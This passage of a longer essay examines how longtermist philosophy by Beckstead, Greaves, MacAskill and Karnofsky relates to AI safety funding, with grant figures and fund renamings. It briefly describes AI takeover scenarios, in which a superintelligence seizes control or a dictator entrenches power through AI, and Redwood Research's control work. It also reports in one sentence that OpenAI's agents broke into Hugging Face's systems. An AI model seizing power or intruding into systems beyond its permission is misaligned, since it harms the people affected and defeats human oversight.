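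Beckstead's career suggests that he did not act on the paragraph on page 11. Someone who did would pay to save lives in rich countries and hope for large ripple effects. Beckstead gave his own money to the poor and spent most of his working life on catastrophic risks. He managed some grants for scientific research at Open Philanthropy, which might count as a broad approach, but a funder can value science without having a view on whose life to save.

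### Page 11 or page 5

The main thesis represents the dissertation best, especially together with a remark on page 5 that reducing existential risk is "potentially the most attractive" route to a better far future. Beckstead's reasons are that it doesn't require detailed predictions about the far future, that the threats are real, and that governments, markets and charities have little incentive to deal with them. He says that much of the dissertation is about existential risk partly for these reasons and partly because it is easy to understand. He thinks that better moral values or political institutions could also improve the trajectory. The paragraph on rich and poor countries is an illustration, which Beckstead could have deleted without changing any of his five steps or four assumptions.

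Critics of AI safety advocacy would make a stronger case by also quoting page 5. Page 11 is more shocking, but it has nothing to do with AI. They can use page 5 and Beckstead's later jobs to argue that an influential funder and advocate probably came to AI safety out of concern for the far future. They would still have to show how he got from existential risk in general to AI in particular. His introduction lists climate change, bioterrorism and nuclear war among the main threats but doesn't name AI, which would fall under "dangerous future technologies".

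## Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism and its revisions

Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) has a section on AI, which Beckstead's introduction didn't name. The section estimates what a donation to AI safety would achieve and lists organisations that work on it. Of the philosophical texts that critics quote, this paper has the most direct connection to AI safety. But the sentence Torres quoted, which says that we can often "simply ignore" the next hundred years, comes from a 2019 version that Greaves and MacAskill had already replaced.

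### Why the argument needs AI

Greaves and MacAskill ask how a society should spend money if it wants to do the most good. Their benchmark for helping people within the next hundred years is mosquito nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. To defend strong longtermism, they need to find only one way of spending $100 that has far larger expected benefits after those hundred years.

One objection to strong longtermism is that the effects of a donation fade, so nobody can predict what difference it will make by the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but they look for exceptions in "persistent states", which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Making the world slightly less likely to enter a bad persistent state therefore has a benefit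 that doesn't fade.

Superintelligent AI could create other kinds of persistent states. It might seize control to gain resources and remove threats to its survival. Or a dictator might use it to conquer the world, put down every rebellion with an AI police force and army, and hand power to a successor system with the same goals. That system could copy itself indefinitely, so old age would never end its rule.

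These scenarios help Greaves and MacAskill answer people who don't think extinction is so terrible, either because they hold a person-affecting view or because they expect most future lives to be miserable. If an AI ruler would preside over a huge population, both groups have reason to care how well that population lives. This answer fails on some narrow person-affecting views, because different people would exist under different rulers and those views don't allow comparisons between worlds with different people in them. Greaves and MacAskill consider those views implausible for that reason.

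Greaves and MacAskill also apply the argument to careers. In their example, a graduate called Adam, choosing between development economics and AI safety research, would do more expected good in AI safety, for much the same reasons that apply to donors. If no existing project looked good enough, a donor could still pay for research into better ones or save the money. In the 2019 version, they suggest setting up a foundation with "a constitutionally written longtermist mission".

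### What $100 is supposed to buy

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety spending achieves. Experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. To be conservative, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The reduction in risk per billion dollars is

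0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion, or 10^-12. The value of that reduction depends on how many people are still to come:

- 10^24 × 10^-12 = 10^12, or a trillion lives
- 10^18 × 10^-12 = 10^6, or a million lives
- 10^14 × 10^-12 = 100 lives

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is the largest population, 10^24, which gives some weight to the possibility that humanity settles the galaxy. They consider this figure cautious because even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans would add 10^32 expected lives. The smallest population, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century and no digital minds.

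Greaves and MacAskill make similar estimates for asteroids and pandemics. For the large and small populations, $100 saves the following number of lives in expectation:

| Use of the $100 | If 10^24 people are to come | If 10^14 people are to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 100 |
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 0.05 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 0.02 |
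| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the paper's smallest estimate, AI safety still does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as mosquito nets, so the conclusion would hold even if Becker is right that space settlements and digital minds are fantasies. Critics cite the trillion figure instead, which makes the argument look as if it depends on science fiction. On the paper's figures for risk and cost, AI safety matches the nets if 25 billion people are still to come, which is about 250 years at ten billion lives a century. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as the nets.

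The other causes do much worse than AI. If 10^14 people are still to come, spending on pandemics does slightly less good than spending on mosquito nets, and looking for the remaining asteroids does far less. NASA's asteroid survey does more good than the nets, but it has already found most of the large asteroids. So for anyone who rejects the much larger population estimates, the paper's case for strong longtermism depends on AI.

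The AI estimate also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid estimate starts from known costs and collision rates, but the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is Greaves and MacAskill's judgement. If the same money prevented one catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in 100, AI safety would save only as many lives per dollar as the nets, assuming 10^14 future people. Greaves and MacAskill also consider an even more pessimistic case, in which the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, saving 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that the issue is contentious and that these numbers need more research.

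Money for AI safety might also do harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think harm at least as likely as success. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it is hard to be sure about a particular grant. In 2019 they suggested that a donor might fund safety work at OpenAI, which has since become one of the leading developers of the technology that worried them. A grant to such a company could make its systems safer, help it build them sooner, or both. Their estimate also dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and another $100 probably achieves less now that the field is larger.

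A donor who accepts all the numbers might still balk at the odds. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this worry about "fanaticism" with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Expected value favours the gamble, but they grant that choosing the thousand seems at least permissible. By their own figures, giving $100 to AI safety is exactly that gamble if a quintillion people are yet to live. They find the objection more serious for individuals than for societies, since $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance, and people wear bicycle helmets to avoid smaller risks. Although they tentatively side with expected value in both cases, their argument is more persuasive as advice to a government or a very large foundation than to someone with $100 to give.

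### "Simply ignore" in 2019 and 2021

In the September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They added, "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers." They also wrote in the abstract, which the forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* reproduces, that we can often "simply ignore" shorter-run effects.

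The June 2021 version contains neither sentence. Instead, Greaves and MacAskill write that where the first part of their thesis holds, a donor can pick out the strongest candidates by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". This still means ignoring the near future at first, so the recommended procedure has hardly changed. A donor choosing among fifty projects would shortlist the few with the best effects more than a hundred years from now, and only then consider their earlier effects.

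Some of the other changes are in tone. Greaves and MacAskill called neglecting the far future "a grave moral error" in 2019 and "a serious mistake" in 2021. They dropped the suggestion of a thousand years and kept a hundred. They also added that they don't believe the available near-future benefits are "small in any absolute sense", only that those available for the far future are many times larger.

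The range of decisions the thesis covers changed more. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill argued that strong longtermism was probably true of a fairly wide variety of decisions, including choices within a single charitable cause. Their example was a grantmaker comparing two programmes that treat children for worms. One treats more children per dollar, but the other could be the better choice because it works in a faster-growing country, where the benefits compound more over later generations. This resembles Beckstead's reasoning about ripple effects, but it favours growing countries over stagnant ones, rather than rich countries over poor ones.

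By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill were defending the thesis only for "the most important decision situations facing agents today", mainly how to spend money across all causes and which career to choose. They called it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also dominate in a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child. Yet *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a short restatement by Greaves and colleagues from around the same time, makes the claim for "many situations". Greaves and MacAskill may have narrowed what they were prepared to defend in a technical paper without changing their minds about other decisions.

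Greaves and MacAskill softened their most provocative sentence in the 2021 version, but they also raised their most provocative figure, the number of lives saved per $100. The 2019 version put it at 1,000, assuming the same reduction in risk per billion dollars but only 10^15 future people. The 2021 figure of a trillion is a billion times larger, almost entirely because they now gave weight to space settlement in their main estimate.

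### Who still quotes the old version

Torres quoted the 2019 sentence in July 2021, only weeks after the revision. Greaves and MacAskill had called the earlier version "Work in Progress", and a careful critic should have checked for a newer one. But someone writing an essay over several months can easily miss such a change, and the quotation still described what the thesis implied for donors. It was less fair as a description of how longtermists evaluate actions in general, because by then Greaves and MacAskill no longer defended the thesis for such a wide range of decisions.

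Earlier critics had been less careful with the sentence's wording. In late 2020 Vaden Masrani, a co-host of the podcast Increments, wrote in *against longtermism* that according to longtermism "one should simply ignore" the consequences of the next 100 to 1,000 years. Masrani then quoted the original passage, but the paraphrase drops "often" and "in the first instance", which turns a way of drawing up a shortlist into a rule never to consider the present.

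Academic critics also still use the 2019 text. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that published both versions, lists a later paper by Karri Heikkinen that attributes the thesis about "a wide class of decision situations" to the 2019 version and argues against that thesis. The 2019 paper's old web address now leads to the institute's page for Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 version, which has a new date and number but no note that it replaces an earlier version. A reader who follows an old link to check Torres's quotation will not find the sentence and may conclude that Torres invented it.

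The paper is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, the 2025 Oxford volume that Greaves and colleagues edited. Other contributors to the volume cite a 2023 draft that seems close to the 2021 version. Greaves and Tarsney quote its thesis, that effects on the far future are "the most important feature of our actions today", in the same words as the 2021 version. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite it for a population of 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and up to 10^45 if it doesn't, the same range as before. This suggests that the main thesis and the size of the population estimates have been stable since 2021. It is weaker evidence that individual sentences are unchanged, so critics who quote the paper today should use the wording in the Oxford chapter.

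### What the revision proves

Greaves and MacAskill may have deleted the sentence because Masrani or other readers had complained about it. A critic might suspect that they found it embarrassing and hoped nobody would notice the deletion, but complaints would be a good reason to revise it, since philosophers circulate working papers partly to find out which sentences mislead people. They can't have been responding to Torres's essays, which came out later.

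The revision seems mostly to improve the presentation, though it does claim that the thesis covers fewer decisions. Both versions recommend AI safety to donors and to graduates choosing a career, and both describe strong longtermism as of "the utmost importance". Readers can therefore rely on either version to establish whether Greaves and MacAskill put the far future first when deciding where money should go.

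The 2021 version also contains a reply to the worry that strong longtermism would justify atrocities, a worry Torres later raised with Häggström's example of the lunatic in Germany. In a note about the French Revolution and the guillotine, Greaves and MacAskill say that prohibitions on such serious wrongs may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. The second point is an empirical assumption that wouldn't help in Häggström's example, which stipulates that there is no alternative. The first would help only if the prohibition holds however many future lives are at stake.

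### MacAskill's later work on AI

MacAskill has since made the connection between the far future and AI more explicit. In August 2025 Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, published *Better Futures*, a series of essays he led. He argues that people who care about the long term have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does.

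Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value it could have had. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. These numbers are illustrative, and improving the surviving civilisation may also be much harder than preventing extinction. But the example shows why MacAskill wants more work on preventing AI-enabled dictatorships, choosing the values that AI systems will have, governing space and deciding how to treat digital minds.

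*Beyond Existential Risk*, a later Forethought paper co-written by MacAskill, criticises Bostrom's maxipok rule for similar reasons. The rule makes sense if almost every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, because then avoiding catastrophe is nearly all that matters. MacAskill and his co-author think many futures lie in between, so people can do a great deal of good without changing the probability of an existential catastrophe. The 2021 paper's example of a dictator already suggested this, since his empire might be large, populous and long-lasting and still be a terrible waste of what humanity could have achieved.

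This is better evidence for critics than the 2019 sentence, because it is recent and shows a leading longtermist, MacAskill, openly setting priorities for AI by looking to the far future. But it fits poorly with the idea that public warnings about extinction are a front for his philosophy, because he now argues that extinction has received too large a share of longtermists' attention. He still supports what campaigners who warn only about extinction from AI are asking for, but he no longer treats it as the obvious priority.

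## Funds with longtermist mandates and what they paid for

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill imagined a foundation with a longtermist mission written into its constitution. Within a few years at least five funders with similar missions were paying for AI safety work. Their mandates are the best evidence critics have. A philosopher can defend a conclusion without acting on it, but someone who tells donors that a fund exists to improve the long-term future has promised to spend their money for that purpose.

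Fund managers seem to take a fund's stated scope seriously. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they felt bound to spend the money within the fund's scope. They set aside three quarters for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and the rest for a new AI safety fund.

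### Five funds and their grants

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of the five, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2021 it divided its leadership. Alexander Berger took the causes with "verifiable impact within our lifetimes", and Holden Karnofsky, who announced the change, described his own causes as "directly aimed at affecting the very long-run future". AI safety was one of Karnofsky's causes, so critics can cite his description as an explicit statement of longtermist purpose.

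The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals who wanted to move into the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. The FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, lasted nine months. In August 2022 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, started the Longtermism Fund with Giving What We Can. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* says the two organizations expected MacAskill's forthcoming book to bring longtermism many new supporters, and wanted a fund whose grants those newcomers could understand. They hoped to follow the example of GiveWell, which moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Longtermism Fund granted about $3.5 million in four years.

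| Fund | Years | Stated purpose | Money for AI safety | Typical AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio | Renamed in 2023 | To affect the very long-run future | About $336 million | Median $257,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | To support longtermist projects | About $10 million | Median $25,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Since 2019 | Long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life | About $53 million, plus $29 million in 2025 | Median $100,000 |
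| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | To improve humanity's long-term prospects | About $32 million | From $30,000 to $5 million |
| Longtermism Fund | 2022–2026 | To improve the long-term future | Part of $3.5 million | $70,000 in the first round |

Most of these totals come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (last updated January 2025), which draws on the funders' grant databases. The 2025 figure for Tallinn's fund is from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The FTX total may be too high, since the fund may not have paid out every grant in its database. Open Philanthropy's average AI grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, so a few very large grants account for much of its total. AI safety made up only about 12% of everything it had given.

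Most of the money went to research and training, but some paid for advocacy. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in general support, a month before the centre published its well-known one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI. Later in 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to direct $10–30 million in the first year towards advocacy on American AI policy, which might include lobbying and media campaigns. Critics can therefore trace money from a portfolio with a longtermist purpose to the organisation behind the statement, but the grant doesn't show the motives of the people who signed it, most of whom had no connection to the grant.

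### How the names changed

Open Philanthropy first called this portfolio "global catastrophic risks", when it was still choosing what to work on and publishing on GiveWell's blog. It later renamed the portfolio "Longtermism", then returned to "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023), dated September 29, already uses the restored name.

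Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives the official reason for the change, which is that these risks "aren't only relevant in the long term" and could kill many people in the near future. It adds that the new name is a better parallel for "Global Health and Wellbeing", the other half of Open Philanthropy's work. Open Philanthropy had stopped calling that half "near-termist" in 2021, partly because the new name described the outcomes the work aimed for. This makes the official reason more believable, since the organisation had already used similar reasoning to replace a label that wasn't embarrassing. But it kept the name "Longtermism" in 2021, so something must have changed by 2023.

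Two later name changes had little to do with longtermism. On October 15, 2025, the "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme became "Navigating Transformative AI". In its *AI Program Update* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that some people had mistaken it for an opponent of AI, or of technology in general. On November 18, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its own new name and said its mission remained the same. It had worked mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation for most of its history, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* presents the change as a sign that it now serves many donors. Fortune (2025) had reported an attack by David Sacks on this network of funders eight days before the announcement, but the organisation is unlikely to have chosen a new name in so short a time.

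Longview's Longtermism Fund, which had been renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, is a better example for critics. At first only the name changed, and Giving What We Can still told donors that the fund supported work to "safeguard the long-term future of humanity". On a later version of the fund's page, Giving What We Can described its purpose as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies".

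In 2022, Longview and Giving What We Can told donors that the fund was for improving the long-term future, and hoped it would make people think more about future generations when they voted or chose careers. When Longview closed the fund in 2026, its team wrote on Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that the aim had been to give everyone a way to pay for "effective, legible work on extreme risks". That accurately describes most of the grants, but it leaves out the aims from 2022.

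### Rebranding or correction

Barnes (2023), writing from inside effective altruism, suspected that these changes were cosmetic. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, from November 2023, Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained them almost entirely. Barnes expected the new language to attract more people and money, which longtermists should welcome, but found it "somewhat deceptive" if the motive was the same. Barnes wrote that it is probably bad to sell people on doing something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and aren't open about that. Barnes also found it disorienting that a community that had celebrated MacAskill's book a year earlier had nearly disowned the word "longtermism" without saying why.

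In reply, a researcher who signs as Vanessa objected that Barnes assumed everyone doing the work was a longtermist. She wrote, "I work on technical AI safety, and I am not a longtermist". Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can said that its change of wording "really was not based on PR". He said donors with different values could support the same cause, some to protect future generations and others because they thought a catastrophe was likely within decades. He added that Giving What We Can would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists. If so, the new label is accurate for the category as a whole, but a donor who cares only about people now alive can't rely on it when choosing a project.

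Claire Zabel, who had led Open Philanthropy's work on recruiting longtermists, also denied that public relations was her main reason for favouring the new term. In her experience, people doing outreach often cared about AI or other catastrophes and used "longtermism" out of habit. Her preference grew stronger once she came to expect advanced AI sooner.

Zabel (2023) explains in *EA and Longtermism* that she wrote the first version of her proposal as a memo in July 2022. FTX had not yet collapsed and MacAskill's book had not come out, so she can't have been reacting to either. She may have been reacting to Torres's essays, which were a year old by then. She presents her proposal as a way for some longtermists to have more impact "by their lights", so she was recommending different language partly for longtermist purposes, but she did so on a public forum.

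Another commenter, Arepo, thought the older language had been more misleading. Advocates warned that AI might kill you and everyone you know, but some of them cared far more about whether anyone survived to rebuild than about how many people died. The term "global catastrophic risk" is less misleading in this respect if the people using it really count the deaths of half of humanity as a catastrophe.

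Open Philanthropy's renaming of its portfolio looks mostly like a correction. It returned to an older name, gave its reason and kept telling readers the previous name. Longview's 2026 description of its fund looks more like rebranding, because it no longer mentions the original purpose. Neither case shows that staff had stopped caring about the far future.

### Which grants and criteria changed

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have announced the end of any kind of grant when it renamed the portfolio in 2023. When it renamed the AI programme two years later, it said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking and was "not changing how we prioritize and evaluate grantmaking opportunities". A critic can take this continuity as proof that the longtermist motive survived, but one would also expect it if the grants had never depended on longtermism.

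The criterion in the glossary is more informative. Staff often ask how much a grant reduces the chance of an event "that endangers billions of people". A strict longtermist would ask a different question because, as Barnes points out, the death of everyone is vastly worse on that view than the death of 99% of humanity. By the glossary's criterion, a shelter for 500 survivors would be a poor use of money.

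Similarly, in its 2023 job advertisements, Open Philanthropy sought candidates for its AI policy team who were broadly sympathetic to its premises, and gave Karnofsky's "most important century" essays as one example. It didn't ask them to be longtermists. For the advocacy job, it would accept a Washington veteran with little professional experience of AI if they knew about the existential risks.

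Recruitment probably changed more. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Zabel had argued for shifting a medium-sized share of recruitment from effective altruism to people who simply wanted to prevent existential risks. If funders followed that advice, they would have brought more people like Vanessa into the field, and the new name would have become more accurate.

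Longview changed its priorities as well as its language. As late as March 2022, its core areas were existential risk, institutions for future generations and global priorities research, according to *Longview Philanthropy*, the EA Forum's history of the organisation, compiled by Pablo. Only the first is easy to defend to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. The Longtermism Fund's first round of grants totalled $175,000, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022). The largest grant went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and $30,000 went to a "General Longtermism Team" at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the renamed fund made six grants in 2025. A security official with no interest in the far future could have approved all of them, since they funded work such as AI policy in America and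 Europe, talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and research on whether AI could help people misuse biology.

The Long-Term Future Fund had a "broadly longtermist" remit, while its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, covers only the risks and other effects of powerful AI. The old fund had already been spending mostly on AI for several years. Its managers closed it for reasons unrelated to longtermism: they had other work, were tired of the legal friction that came with unusual grants, and didn't want a new team to inherit a reputation it hadn't earned.

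### How much of the money was longtermist

Estimates of spending in the field's early years suggest that effective altruists paid for most AI safety work, though the estimates come from different people using different definitions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites one estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017 and another that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Toby Ord put the total for 2020 at $10–50 million.

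In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million, a total of $80 million. The same post puts companies' own safety research at about $32 million, academic research at $11 million and individual donations at perhaps $2 million. On these rough figures, the three funders supplied 64% of the money spent on AI safety that year.

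That share could be too high or too low. The British government announced £100 million that April for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and counting a third of this for 2023 would lower the share to about half. But the $46 million probably leaves out a lot of policy work, since Open Philanthropy was aiming to give more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone. If it did so in 2023, the share could have been as high as four fifths. Some of the money also reached researchers indirectly. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million National Science Foundation programme, so a professor could apply for a government grant and receive longtermist money without knowing it.

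Spending has since grown enormously. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, expected well over $500 million in grants for AI and biosecurity that year, at least 60% more than in 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main donors to AI safety, with many figures that are only best guesses:

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
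| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | $38 million | $33 million |
| All others listed | About $56 million | About $410 million |

The donors in the first three rows all had longtermist mandates at some point. They gave about 90% of the listed money in 2025 and will probably give about 77% in 2026. But only the two funds in the third row still had explicitly long-term mandates in 2025. They gave 7% that year and will give about 2% in 2026. So a critic could use the table to claim that longtermist funders pay for most AI safety philanthropy, and a defender could use it to claim that they pay for almost none. The higher figure is better for judging who controls the money, because the same organisations still decide on the grants, while the lower one better reflects what those organisations now promise donors.

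Neither figure includes current spending by companies or governments, which is much harder to estimate. Suppose the leading companies employ a total of 500 safety researchers, at a total cost of $1 million per researcher, and government institutes spend $100 million a year. The donors in the first three rows would then have supplied a little over two fifths of all the money in 2025. If companies count ordinary product testing as safety work, that share could be much smaller.

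New donors are also arriving. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million in 2026. Its interests include AI's effect on young people. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names employees of the AI companies among the field's funders and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI. Critics may soon have more reason to worry about these donors' shareholdings than about their longtermist views.

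Political campaigns also get money from other sources. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that super PACs, which raise unlimited sums for American elections, spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms on behalf of AI safety and populist groups. That is more than Open Philanthropy had planned to spend in the first year of its advocacy programme. Super PACs file lists of their donors and expenses, and critics will have to look in those filings for evidence of what the backers want.

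### What longtermism decides inside Coefficient Giving

Longtermism may affect how Coefficient Giving divides its budget more than which AI grants it makes. In a comment on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?*, a forum user credits a similar point to Max Nadeau, who works on the organisation's technical AI safety grants. People can support work on catastrophic risks without being longtermists, but longtermism clearly affects how much priority the organisation gives that work over other causes.

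Coefficient Giving's budget doesn't look like that of a strong longtermist. In November 2026, it raised its commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion for 2026 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That $1 billion is about as much as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects it to spend on AI safety in the same year. A funder who believed Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, which put AI safety thousands of times ahead of mosquito nets, would not divide its money so evenly. Coefficient Giving instead practises "worldview diversification", putting substantial money behind each moral outlook it finds highly plausible.

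Its AI grants don't all come from the formerly longtermist side either. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million programme to make sure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

### Redwood Research

A funder's mandate is also weak evidence about the people it funds. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, has received money from both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Stan reports that it now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate.

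Hugging Face's customers had good reason to want that investigation regardless of their views on future generations, and OpenAI had its reputation to protect. So Redwood's work would have value for people alive today even if a donor supported it only for the sake of the far future. The $30,000 grant to Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team is harder to justify without the far future, and in that case the mandate is much stronger evidence of why the work seemed worth paying for.

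The motives of Redwood's staff are a separate matter. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, commented under Barnes's post that reducing catastrophic risks would probably "wildly outcompete" traditional ways of helping people who already exist, because advanced AI might make their lives more than a thousand times better. This argument is about living people, though it is stranger than those most campaigners would use. Greenblatt also didn't want people to lose sight of how extraordinary the future might be. Nobody could have inferred this mix of views from Coefficient Giving's mandate, and Greenblatt's colleagues may well think differently.

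Critics can make a stronger claim about how funders select projects. A funder worried about extinction will choose Redwood over a group that studies biased hiring software, even if the researchers at both are thinking only of people alive today. Enough choices like that would give the field longtermist priorities even if no one working in it were a longtermist. Measuring this effect would require knowing which projects the funders turned down and why, which they rarely publish.

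## Karnofsky's essays on the most important century

Holden Karnofsky ran the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy in 2021, when he wrote a series of blog posts that tried to explain why a funder who wants to improve the long-term future should start with AI. He argued that this could be the most important century in human history, because AI might soon determine what kind of civilisation spreads through the galaxy.

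### From malaria nets to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later Open Philanthropy, and he spent his early career comparing ways to prevent malaria and treat intestinal worms. After leaving Open Philanthropy, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune a month later. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and his Carnegie Endowment biography discloses that he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

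Unlike the philosophers, Karnofsky was explaining decisions his organisation had already made. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the longtermist team was "making very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. He thought it unhealthy to bet so much on reasoning that existed only in conversations and Google Docs and "wasn't really rigorous". The team therefore wrote long technical reports that sceptics could criticise, and Karnofsky wrote the series to show how the reports fit together. Because the grants came first, the series is better evidence of why Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety than of any later change in its priorities.

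### The five claims

In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), Karnofsky summarizes the argument in five claims. The first is that the long-run future will be radically unfamiliar. He asks readers to imagine "digital people", conscious minds made of software who could copy themselves, run at different speeds and live in any virtual environment. Such people could settle the galaxy and stay there for billions of years, in something like a utopia or under rulers nobody could ever remove.

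The second claim is that this future could arrive much sooner than people expect, because of a feedback loop between ideas and resources. Suppose eight people grow eight units of food and each has one idea that raises the harvest by half. The harvest is now

8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205 units.

If the extra food supports more people, the next round has 205 people with 205 ideas, and growth keeps accelerating. Karnofsky thinks economies worked roughly like this for most of history. But about two centuries ago, richer societies stopped having more children, so in the example the same eight people eat better and have another eight ideas. AI could restore the loop if it could do research, because a growing economy could build more computers, run more AI researchers on them and use their ideas to grow faster. New ideas also become harder to find, so growth accelerates only if the number of researchers rises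 quickly enough to compensate.

Karnofsky calls this kind of AI "PASTA" (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), and his third claim is that someone will probably build it this century. He relied mainly on a method that estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. He uses a broader term, transformative AI, for AI that brings about a qualitatively different future, and he put the chance of it arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that these dates now look late.

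The fourth claim is a reply to readers who find all this too wild to take seriously. Karnofsky argues in the full text, *“Most Important Century” Series*, that the alternatives are wild too. If the economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or roughly three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. So growth has to slow eventually, and people alive now live in a very unusual period even if it slows tomorrow. Someone who expects humanity to need another 100,000 years to settle the galaxy must also accept that we live near the very beginning of humanity's history.

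This reply makes the conclusion less absurd, but it doesn't show that it is true. The growth argument puts us in an extraordinary period of several thousand years, and Karnofsky still needs the forecasts about AI to narrow that period to this century. Gleiberman counts Karnofsky's treatment of "wild" ideas among the ways that leaders reassure recruits. It does serve that purpose, though Karnofsky also says the wildness kept him sceptical of these arguments for years.

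His last claim is that humanity isn't ready. Because many actions could make things better or worse, he ends with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. He advises readers to do the few things that seem helpful on almost any view, such as research on keeping AI systems under human control, and to put themselves in a position to do more later.

### Which steps need the far future

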